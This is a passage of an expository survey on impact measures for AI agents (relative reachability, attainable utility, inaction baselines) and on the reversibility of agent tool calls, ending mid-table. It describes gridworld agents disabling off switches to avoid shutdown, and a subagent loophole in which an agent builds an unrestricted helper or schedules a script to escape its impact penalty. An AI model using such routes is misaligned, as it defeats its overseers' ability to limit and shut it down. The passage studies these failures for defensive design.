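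The fixed maximum creates a bad incentive whenever a task requires something irreversible. Once the agent has broken the first egg, it has incurred the full penalty, so further damage adds nothing to it. Krakovna (2018) calls this the "what the hell effect" in *AI Safety*, a summary of the work for general readers.

Relative reachability avoids the fixed maximum by considering every state instead of the baseline alone:

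d_RR(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0).

S is the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of states. For each state x in S, the formula takes its reachability from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the actual state. A positive result means x has become harder to reach. Negative results count as zero, so new options can't make up for lost ones. The penalty is the average of these losses. It is 0 if no state has become harder to reach and approaches 1 as the agent cuts itself off from nearly everything it could have reached from the baseline.

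Because the formula compares states one by one, it also depends on which options are lost. Suppose a room has two vases, and only the first is broken in the baseline, while the agent has broken only the second. Two of the four possible states are reachable in either case, so counting reachable states would show no difference. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4, because one of the four states, the one with only the first vase broken, is reachable in the baseline but not after the agent's action.

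With the stepwise baseline, the formula has to include the rollouts. It replaces R(b, x) with a weighted average over the simulated future,

(1 − γ) × Σ γ^k × R(b_k, x),

where b_k is the state after k steps of doing nothing, starting from b, and the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It treats R(s, x) in the same way. Suppose γ is 0.99 in this average, distance doesn't affect reachability, and a vase on the belt breaks after two steps. The agent then pays 0.99², or about 98%, of the penalty for breaking the vase immediately. Turner and colleagues had compared the two futures at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it.

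### Tests in three small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in gridworlds, simulated environments made of squares. Besides the sushi restaurant and the vase on the belt, they used a room in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. After either path, the agent can't return to the starting state because it ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability measure is therefore at its maximum for both paths. The relative reachability measure is higher for the path that pushes the box into the corner, because that rules out many more positions of the box.

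Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, or complete attempts at the task, and gradually stopped trying random actions. The researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best one for each penalty in each environment. They scored behaviour from 0 (undesired) to 1 (desired) and averaged the scores over 20 runs with different random seeds.

| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
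|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass only if undiscounted | Fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass only if undiscounted and counting losses alone | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |

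The formula above counts only losses of reachability. When it is undiscounted, meaning that γ is 1, it gives no penalty for rescuing the vase from the belt, because taking the vase off is reversible. The agent therefore has nothing to offset. The researchers also tried a version that penalises gains in reachability as well, and that version does penalise the rescue.

Attainable utility matched relative reachability in the sushi and box tests, and it also passed the vase test with the stepwise baseline. With the inaction baseline, the version that counted only losses sometimes avoided offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to incomplete training.

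One of the passes is misleading. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline should have led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. It didn't, because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna called this an artefact of the test environment.

The DeepMind team's post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* attributes interference and offsetting to the baseline, although a suitable deviation measure can sometimes prevent them. It attributes the failure in the box test to the unreachability measure, and no choice of baseline fixes that failure.

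These results are a proof of concept. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test, so those two tests mainly check that a penalty doesn't cause new problems. Only the box test, where the same agent scored 0, shows a penalty preventing damage. The researchers also chose β using a score that measured what they really wanted and was hidden from the agent. Developers who had such a score for a real task would have little need for an impact measure.

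Without one, choosing β is risky. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a weight so high that the AI does nothing and reducing it until the AI becomes useful. They warned that the range between useless and dangerous may be so narrow that a single reduction skips over it.

In a fourth test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached the goal. With the inaction baseline, agents left the switch alone if their penalty counted both gained and lost options, but disabled it if the penalty counted only losses, probably because staying on gives an agent more options. Undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline and a losses-only penalty had passed the other three tests but failed this one. But penalising gains also discourages changes that people would welcome. Krakovna and colleagues didn't run this test with the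 stepwise baseline, because their way of computing rollouts assumes an environment without chance.

### One vase, two vases, a hundred

Relative reachability penalizes greater damage more heavily, as intended, but the penalty grows in a way that a supervisor might not expect.

Suppose a room contains n vases. Each is intact or broken, the agent can break any of them independently, and nobody ever mends one. There are then 2^n possible states. If every vase is intact, the agent can reach all of them. After it has broken k vases, it can reach only the states in which those k are broken, and there are 2^(n−k) of these. With γ equal to 1 and a baseline in which every vase is intact, the share of states lost is

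1 − 2^(−k).

Krakovna and colleagues work out the case of breaking one of two vases, which gives 1/2. The general formula extends their example and does not appear in their paper.

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Added by the last vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 | Almost exactly 1 | Almost nothing |

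The penalty rises with each vase broken but soon levels off, so breaking a hundred vases carries less than twice the penalty of breaking one. The number of vases in the room makes no difference, so breaking one of two carries the same penalty as breaking one of a thousand.

This means the "what the hell effect" can return in a weaker form. Suppose breaking a vase saves the agent one unit of reward. A β just above 2 stops it from breaking the first vase. If its task has already required it to break ten other things, β would have to exceed 2,048 to protect the next one. But with β that high, the penalty for the ten necessary breaks would be 2,046 units of reward, and the agent would do better to abandon any task worth less than that.

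The curve flattens because every combination of intact and broken vases has the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, because people care about some far more than others, and learning the weights from human feedback. Different weights can change the shape of the curve. For example, a designer could put equal weight on the n states in which exactly one vase survives, and none on the rest. Each broken vase then removes one of these states, so the penalty for breaking k vases is k/n. In a room with 100 vases, it would be 0.01 for one broken vase and 1 for all of them. Few people care about those particular states, but the example shows that the choice of weights can make a measure of this kind proportional to the damage.

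Weights can also express that some losses are worse than others of the same size. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about what people value. This makes the approach less appealing, since it was partly meant to spare designers from specifying human values in detail. Krakovna tentatively replied that a separate term for impact might still be easier for people to interpret than a single learned reward.

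The measured loss also depends on how states are described. If an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, every file is still on the company's computers, so a description that covers only those computers would show almost no loss. The loss appears only if the description includes who has seen the file, because the agent can't return to a state in which the stranger hasn't seen it.

### What the measure requires

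Computing relative reachability exactly requires the reachability between every pair of states. A folder of 20 files, each either present or deleted, has about a million states and more than a trillion ordered pairs. Real files also have contents, which makes the number far larger. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure is not practical beyond gridworlds. They suggest using a set of representative states, or giving the agent credit for reaching a state similar to the target.

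Their 2020 paper tested one approximation. Its measure rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, which creates the same incentives as relative reachability in environments without randomness. In puzzles with two boxes and two coins, the agent had to collect the coins, which then disappeared for good. An agent rewarded only for reversibility caused two side effects per episode by pushing boxes to places it couldn't recover them from. An agent using the exact measure caused none. With three boxes and three coins, the exact version ran out of memory. A small neural network that estimated the measure still worked, but it allowed about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

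The inaction baselines also require a simulator that can predict what will happen if the agent does nothing, and the gridworld experiments used a perfect one. For an agent that works on real computers, a language model might make the prediction instead. *GlobeBench* (2026) tested 20 models as simulators. An impact measure most needs to catch changes that an action doesn't name, but all 20 models did worse on actions that caused such changes than on actions that changed nothing. On 32 questions about how side effects spread, the models were right only 38% of the time.

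Even with a perfect simulator, we have to define what doing nothing means. In a gridworld, it means the agent stays where it is. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the stepwise baseline doesn't penalise the agent if it spills the coffee while driving. Lindner and colleagues add that inaction from the start is no safer if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. A software agent that stops halfway through moving a database could also leave the service broken, and other damage to the service might then look small by comparison.

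A better baseline for the car would be to keep following the road. For the database, it might be to finish the move or to restore the old copy. But a designer can't choose such a baseline without knowing what the agent is doing, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is hard to define one that doesn't depend on the task.

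## Attainable utility: impact as changed ability to reach goals

Relative reachability averages over every possible state of the world, most of which hardly anyone cares about. Attainable utility is a deviation measure based on goals instead. It compares how well an agent could do at each of several goals after an action with how well it could have done after doing nothing. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed penalising agents for this difference, a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP).

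The method is meant for cases where a designer writes the wrong reward and corrects it later. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the designer can fix the reward and has lost only some time. If the robot has already broken an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. The designer can't tell the robot to protect the correct goal, because nobody has written that goal down yet. But many goals depend on the same machine, so a robot that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one.

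### The formula

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that the agent doesn't try to maximise. For goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The size of this sum depends on the units of the rewards, so Turner and colleagues divide it by the total value the agent could attain after doing nothing:

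scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

The agent then learns from

task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where λ sets how heavily impact counts against the task. The ratio is 0 if the action changes none of the agent's abilities and 1 if it removes them all. In most of their tests, finishing the task earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing further. Finishing was therefore worth 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 the agents never finished.

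Actions that are easy to undo receive a small penalty. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved a limit for goals whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most k steps, the value of any such goal differs between them by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.996 and k at 10, that is about 4% of the most a goal could be worth.

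### Why gains count as impact

Because the formula uses an absolute value, it also penalizes an agent for becoming more able to reach its auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues included gains so that an agent would not avoid shutdown. A robot that hides from shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, so a formula that counted only losses would not penalize hiding.

Comparing one step ahead is not enough to prevent this. If the robot has two steps in which to disable the switch, AUP calculates the value of doing nothing at the first step on the assumption that the robot will then pursue the auxiliary goal as well as possible, which includes disabling the switch at the second step. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays on, the penalty is then 1, although with γ at 0.996 the difference in value between staying on and being off is 250. The full version of AUP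 therefore simulates several further steps of inaction before comparing the values.

However, AUP also penalises improvements. An agent that repairs a company's broken backup system makes many goals easier to reach, and the penalty may be as large as for breaking a working one. The task reward can outweigh the penalty if someone asked for the repair, but otherwise the agent has a reason to leave the system broken. A designer could penalise only losses and protect the off switch by other means, but safe shutdown would then depend entirely on that protection.

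### One goal for each vase

With relative reachability, breaking a hundred vases carried less than twice the penalty of breaking one. Attainable utility can make the penalty proportional to the damage. Suppose again that a room contains n vases, which the agent can break but nobody can mend. The designer chooses one goal per vase, worth 1 while that vase is intact and 0 once it is broken. Breaking k vases reduces k of the n values from 1 to 0, so the average change is k/n.

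Other goals give very different results for the same damage. The table shows the average change in value in a room with 100 vases, compared with leaving them all intact, assuming that distance doesn't matter. The figures follow from the formula and do not come from the papers.

| Auxiliary goals | 1 broken | 10 broken | All 100 broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal per vase: keep it intact | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
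| A single goal: keep the whole set intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A single goal: keep at least one vase intact | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One goal per combination of intact and broken vases | 0.5 | 0.999 | Almost exactly 1 |
| Goals that give every combination a random reward between 0 and 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.5 |

The last row is surprising, because Turner and colleagues used random goals of this kind in their tests. An agent with 90 vases left can still reach 2^90 combinations, and the best of them is almost certainly about as good as the best one it lost. The average change becomes large only when very few vases remain.

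The choice of divisor also affects the penalty. The original formula recalculates the scale at every step, so if the agent breaks the vases one at a time, the penalty is 1/100 for the first, 1/50 for the 51st and 1 for the last. The total for all 100 is about 5.2, compared with 1 for breaking them all in a single action. Dividing by the number of goals, as Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli did in 2020, avoids this discrepancy.

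The same choice would arise for a table of customer records. If each record had its own goal, the penalty would grow with the number of records deleted, but if the only goal were "the shop can take orders", the penalty would stay at zero until the deletions stopped the shop from taking them. We can't determine mathematically which of these better describes the damage.

### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each designed to tempt the agent into a different mistake:

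- pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck
- bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
- disabling an off switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- blocking a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent used 30 random auxiliary goals and learned their values over 6,000 practice episodes of at most 20 steps each. It earned 1 point for completing the task. The researchers subtracted 2 points from its score for making the mistake, but the agent never observed this deduction. Most versions had a perfect model of the world and planned nine steps ahead.

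| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model of the world | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP compared with inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
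| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

These results are better evidence for the stepwise baseline and for counting gains than for replacing states with goals. The relative reachability agent used inaction from the start as its baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains too.

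AUP needs a smaller calculation than relative reachability because it learns one set of values per goal rather than a value for every pair of states. In the crate test, five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the ability to reach one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to reach others. But their gridworlds had only dozens of states, and the vase calculation suggests that random goals become less sensitive to damage as the number of reachable states grows.

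### A larger test in SafeLife

In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, turned this into a set of puzzles for testing side effects. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and a small disturbance can spread far beyond where it began. Wainwright and Eckersley thought impact measures needed more research before they could work in worlds this large and changeable.

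Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP there the following year. The agent earned rewards for building patterns of grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. Its reward ignored green cells, but the researchers used them to score side effects. They compared where the green cells were at the end of each episode with where they would have been if the agent had never interfered.

SafeLife has billions of states, too many to assign a random reward to each one. Instead, the agent acted at random for its first 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a neural network to compress its observations into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue it, then 3.9 million learning the real task with the AUP penalty.

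The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and with a simple alternative that penalises every cell that differs from its starting value.

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP | Simple penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
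| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty avoided side effects well in the first three tasks because nothing changed unless the agent disturbed it, so counting changed cells was close to what the researchers were scoring. When new cells appeared by themselves, the agent with this penalty usually wandered without completing anything. AUP penalized the agent little for moving crates, since it could move them back.

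The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time. In a separate comparison of settings on the first task, the standard version of AUP left just over half of the side effects, rather than 28%, while earning 98% of the reward. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, though every version of AUP caused fewer than the agent without a penalty.

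It is also unclear why a single learned goal works. In an earlier gridworld, AUP needed about five goals, and adding more reduced side effects. In SafeLife, versions with four or eight goals did poorly, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to reach, so any one of them can stand in for the rest. If so, a designer doesn't have to guess the right goals. But in SafeLife, the valuable things were patterns the agent could see. A goal learned from pictures of a computer screen might have nothing to do with whether a confidential file stays private.

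### Keeping future tasks possible

A designer can also choose as goals the tasks the agent may be given next. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that side effects matter because people may want other tasks done in the same environment. A robot that breaks a vase, for example, can't later put flowers in it. Their agent receives a bonus for every possible future task it could still complete, instead of a penalty for change.

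In the simplest version, each task i is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. Each task adds its state's reachability to the bonus. Reachability is the expected value of γ^N_i, where N_i is the number of steps the task would take.

This version gives the agent a reason to interfere, for instance by taking the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added an imaginary reference agent, which does nothing during the current task and then attempts the same future task. If it needs N′_i steps, the contribution becomes the expected value of

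γ^max(N_i, N′_i).

The slower of the two agents determines the bonus. If the real agent could finish a task in three steps and the reference agent in ten, the task counts as taking ten. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the reference agent can no longer complete any task that requires it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the dish. In tests, adding the reference agent stopped the real agent from interfering, which it had previously done in every episode. When a neural network estimated the bonus, adding the reference agent reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

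This approach doesn't discourage improvements, because an agent loses nothing by making a task easier. But unlike AUP, it doesn't discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the reference agent can't complete any future task, so the bonus is zero whether or not the real agent disables the switch.

People can choose goals more easily if they think in terms of future tasks. An office manager could hardly assign weights to the states of a computer network, but could list jobs that must still be possible tomorrow, such as sending invoices. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the likelihood of different tasks from human feedback. Anything missing from the list would still be unprotected.

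### Acting through a second agent

All these measures depend on what the agent itself could do, so an agent that can get something else to act for it has a loophole. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on low-impact AI, set out this objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020).

In Armstrong's example, a robot earns a reward when any robot steps on a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to step on a red button, so the penalty depends on how quickly the robot could get there. The robot builds a second robot from spare parts and programs it to wait for two turns and then act without restrictions. Building it doesn't change how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, so there is no penalty. From then on, the first robot does nothing. The stepwise baseline compares its action with doing nothing, so the penalty is always zero, whatever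 the second robot does.

Simulating further steps closes part of the loophole. If the simulation assumes that the first robot continues to do nothing, the second robot can't behave well in the simulation and badly in reality, because the simulation and reality are the same. Armstrong showed that if the simulation assumes any other course of action, the second robot can do this by checking whether the first is following that course.

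Using inaction from the start as the baseline limits the trick in another way. The first robot can still use a helper to gain more power than the penalty would normally allow, but it is penalized for giving up its own abilities. For example, if it has to hand over its legs, it can no longer reach the red button by itself. It also can't keep full control of the helper, because whatever it could order the helper to do counts as one of its own abilities.

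Including the helper's abilities in the penalty would require a definition of a helper. Armstrong points out that a rolling boulder could press the blue button just as well. More generally, an agent can lower its measured power by restricting its own future choices, even without building anything. Satisfying the penalty for many goals at once would be harder, though Armstrong expects a sufficiently capable agent to do it.

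Software agents can already delegate in this way. A coding agent could write a script, schedule it to run at midnight, and then do nothing. A measure that covered only the next step would register almost no impact, while one based on a simulation of the following day could include the script's effects if the simulation was accurate.

### From computed values to evaluators' scores

AUP has reached language-model agents mainly in a looser form. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a 2026 paper by Overman and Bayati, keeps the shape of the penalty but replaces the computed values with scores from any kind of evaluator, such as a smaller language model. If q_i(s, a) is evaluator i's score for an action and a₀ is a designated cautious action, then

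Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|.

The agent's own score for an action is U(s, a), and the system chooses the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ × Δ(s, a).

It raises λ after a harmful choice and lowers it after a harmless one, aiming for a rate of harm that the user has set.

Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about five available actions at each step. Five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same actions, each for a different concern, such as harm or honesty. The cautious action was the one with the fewest ethical violations. The results below are averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

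| Method | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the violation rate was about 41% lower than without a penalty, and the reward was about the same. The paper's text describes this as halving the rate. The zero in the first row is true by definition, because the method counts only violations beyond those of the cleanest available action.

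These scores are much easier to obtain than the values in the original formula, but they no longer measure impact in the same sense. An evaluator's score may reflect how bad an action sounds rather than what it makes possible or impossible. Taking the absolute value also penalizes an action when the evaluators consider it more honest or less harmful than the cautious one.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) estimate an agent's abilities more directly in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, by measuring how strongly its actions influence the states it later reaches. Their method learns this from records of what agents observed and did, without a list of goals. In two kinds of small text game where they could also calculate this influence directly, the estimates ranked states similarly to the calculated values, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. They also applied the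 method to agents that browse websites and use tools.

Song and colleagues use the measure to evaluate agents' capabilities, and suggest that it could help people monitor agents by identifying influential actions. It would be less suitable as an impact penalty. Krakovna and colleagues had earlier objected that total influence can stay the same when an agent loses one option and gains another, for instance by replacing the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase.

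### What a real workplace would require

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM, argues that impact measures remain limited to fairly simple environments because they require the state to be observable. Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row, since an agent's actions are easier to observe than the state of the world. This limit doesn't require describing the world, but it can't distinguish a single harmless deletion from a single disastrous one.

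The values are as hard to obtain as the state. The SafeLife agent needed a million steps of practice to learn how well it could pursue one goal, and made mistakes along the way. A company can't let an agent practise this way on its live database. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents AUP's results in gridworlds and in worlds based on the Game of Life, where failed attempts harm nobody.

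For a proposed deletion in a company's database, the formula compares how well the company's agent could take orders or pay staff with and without the deletion. The label "delete" omits this difference. Computing it exactly would require the best possible plan for each goal, starting from the complete state of the company's systems and the people who use them. Nobody has that information about a real workplace, so a gate has to estimate the parts that matter most, such as whether a backup exists and which services still read the table.

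## Reversibility: whether an effect can be undone

A backup can reduce what would be a permanent loss to an hour's inconvenience, so a gate has to check whether one exists. The formulas for impact assume that someone can work out which states remain reachable. Researchers in automated planning, who build programs that find sequences of actions leading to a goal, have studied the narrower problem of whether later actions can undo a given one.

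### An undo as a plan

Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action reversible if other actions can undo its effects and return the world to its original state. If a(s) is the state that action a produces from state s, then a sequence of further actions π is a reverse plan when

π(a(s)) = s.

An action may have a reverse plan in some states and none in others, so the definition always refers to a set of states. Faber and colleagues call an action *uniformly* reversible if a single reverse plan works in every state in the set. Someone who labels a tool "reversible" claims something close to this, since the label covers every use of the tool.

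In *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues worked out when every action of a given type can be undone in every possible state. For example, unloading a package undoes loading it, whatever the truck, package or place. But the general condition is strict. The action and its reverse plan may involve only facts already fixed by the action's precondition, which is what must be true before the action can happen. A package must be at the depot before anyone can load it there, so it is always clear where to put it back.

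Many computer commands fail this condition. Suppose a command sets a support ticket's status to "closed", whatever the status was before. Open tickets and tickets on hold end up in the same state, so no reverse plan can reliably restore the earlier status. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) show in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* that a larger recovery budget doesn't help, because the information needed to reverse the action is missing. Likewise, deleting or overwriting a file leaves the same result whatever the file contained, so its owner can recover the contents only if a copy exists somewhere else.

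Canonaco and colleagues also calculate the cost of undoing an action. In their example, an agent shops online, and every step costs 1 except returning an item, which costs 10. Undoing "add to cart" costs 1. Undoing an order means getting the item back in the cart. This costs at least 3 if the item hasn't shipped, because the agent has to cancel the order, find the item again and add it, and at least 12 if it has shipped. Neither cost has an upper limit, since the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it.

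A possible recovery is therefore different from a guaranteed one, and even a guaranteed recovery may have no limit on the effort it takes. Canonaco and colleagues applied these distinctions to 1,871 actions from standard planning problems and found a possible recovery for 900. For 383 of those, they found a guaranteed recovery with a fixed limit on effort. For another 506, recovery was guaranteed as long as repeated attempts eventually succeed, but the effort required could not be known in advance. All but two of those 506 came from a single set of problems, so the proportions mean little outside the benchmark.

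Reversibility depends on the effect, the person or agent who has to undo it, the information they have saved, and the time and money they can spend. A customer can cancel an order on Monday but not after it ships on Tuesday. An administrator may be able to restore a mailbox when the agent that emptied it can't.

### Restoration, compensation and outside help

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) turned this idea into five classes for the tool calls of AI agents. A class describes a call that succeeds as requested, in a stated environment and for a stated user. If a call has several effects, the least recoverable one determines the class. A call the system doesn't recognise counts as irreversible.

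| Class | What recovery requires | Tool with this draft label | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Show pending changes in Git | Act |
| R1, restorable | A saved earlier state that the agent can write back | Commit to Git | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Create a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
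| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Unstage changes in Git | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Change data with a database query | Never act alone |

An agent can restore an earlier state only if that state is fully recorded, the agent already has the authority to write it back without help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. A log of a change to a customer's address meets the first requirement if it includes the old address. But an agent without permission to edit addresses can't restore the old one, and restoring it wouldn't bring back a parcel already on its way to the wrong house.

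Compensation makes up for an effect without erasing it. A refund returns a customer's money, but the payment and the refund both stay on the statement. People can disagree about whether the remaining difference is acceptable. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four similar classes and counts sending an email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count the delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Either answer can be right depending on the email, because a correction repairs most of the harm from a wrong meeting time but none of the harm from a leaked list of patients.

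Disclosure is the clearest example of an irreversible effect, because part of what changes is what other people know. But it is not always clear whether an action counts as disclosure. For example, editing a shared document may automatically notify a client. Waghmare and Sufi classify such an edit by whether someone can restore the document, and ignore the notification. A stricter reader could call the edit irreversible because the client may already have seen the notification.

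### How MCP annotations compare

Waghmare and Sufi gave each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers a draft class from R0 to R4. They then converted the tools' MCP annotations into the same five classes. A read-only tool became R0. Any other tool became R4 if it deals with outside parties, R3 if it is destructive but does not deal with outside parties, and R1 if neither applies. The conversion never produces R2, because no annotation describes compensation.

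Of the 481 tools whose annotations could be verified, 118 (24.5%) had different classes in the two sets. The annotations gave a higher class for 85 of these tools and a lower one for 33.

| Draft class | Tools compared | Same class | Annotations higher | Annotations lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 303 | 280 | 23 | – |
| R1, restorable | 28 | 7 | 19 | 2 |
| R2, compensable | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
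| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
| R4, irreversible | 98 | 73 | – | 25 |

Most of the agreement comes from tools that change nothing. Of the 178 tools that have some effect according to the draft labels, 95 (53%) are classed differently in the annotations. If a gate required approval for tools classed R2 or higher, using the annotations instead of the draft labels would add 41 tools to those needing approval and remove 20. Of those 20, 10 are read-only according to the annotations but irreversible according to the draft labels.

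The destructive annotation can mislead in either direction about whether an effect can be undone. A developer could reasonably mark a tool as destructive whether it erases a file for good or moves it to a recycle bin for 30 days, since both remove something, but the owner can restore the binned file in seconds. A message to a customer destroys nothing, yet the sender can't undo it once the customer has read it. The open-world annotation does cover messages, but it is also a poor guide to reversibility because it applies equally to sending a contract and to saving a private draft on an outside service.

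These figures compare two sets of labels, and either set may be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi drafted theirs with the help of AI. Sufi then rated 148 tools from a sample of 150, but 139 of these ratings were AI proposals that Sufi approved in batches. Sufi's ratings matched the draft for only 75 tools and were higher for 67 and lower for six. Some of the AI's proposals were plainly mistaken. For example, it rated a browser search tool as having no effect, although the tool can write its results to a file.

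The 51% match rate is lower than it would be for the full list of tools, because Sufi's sample included every tool from the small R1 and R2 classes. Weighting the results by the size of each class gives about 74%. Reviewers find it fairly easy to recognise a tool that does nothing, or one whose effect can't be undone.

The draft labels put 31 tools in the restorable class, which means an agent may use them without asking. Sufi agreed about only one of them, and rated 15 as compensable, 10 as hard to recover and five as irreversible. If a co-author of the scheme disagrees this much with its draft labels, other companies are unlikely to apply it consistently without clearer instructions.

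### Trying to undo real changes

Waghmare and Sufi's experiments are more informative than their labels, because in the experiments they made real changes and then tried to undo them. They tested each case on only two to four small examples, chosen to probe particular claims, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often.

The first tests used Git, a system that stores successive versions of a project. A commit adds a new version to a branch, and the documented way to undo it is a "soft reset", which moves the branch back by one version without changing the files. After an ordinary commit, this restored everything that Waghmare and Sufi measured. They then repeated the test while a merge was pending, meaning that a developer had begun to combine two lines of work but had not yet recorded the result. The reset restored the branch, the files and the list of changes ready to commit,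 but not the markers Git uses to recognize a pending merge. If the developer committed again, Git would record an ordinary version with no link to the second line of work.

The same undo can also remove the wrong commit. When a colleague committed after the agent did, moving the branch back by one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's.

In SQLite, a small database system, an agent created a table and the researchers undid this by dropping the table. This normally worked, but if a colleague had added a row in the meantime, dropping the table destroyed that row too. The database would still have passed a check against its original state, because it looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. When the researchers checked for later changes before trying to undo the agent's action, they found the row and left the table in place.

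They saw the same pattern with text files. They tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit. The first restored a saved copy of the whole file. The second did so only if nobody had edited the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and removed only the agent's changes.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
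|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Edit undone | Edit undone | Edit undone |
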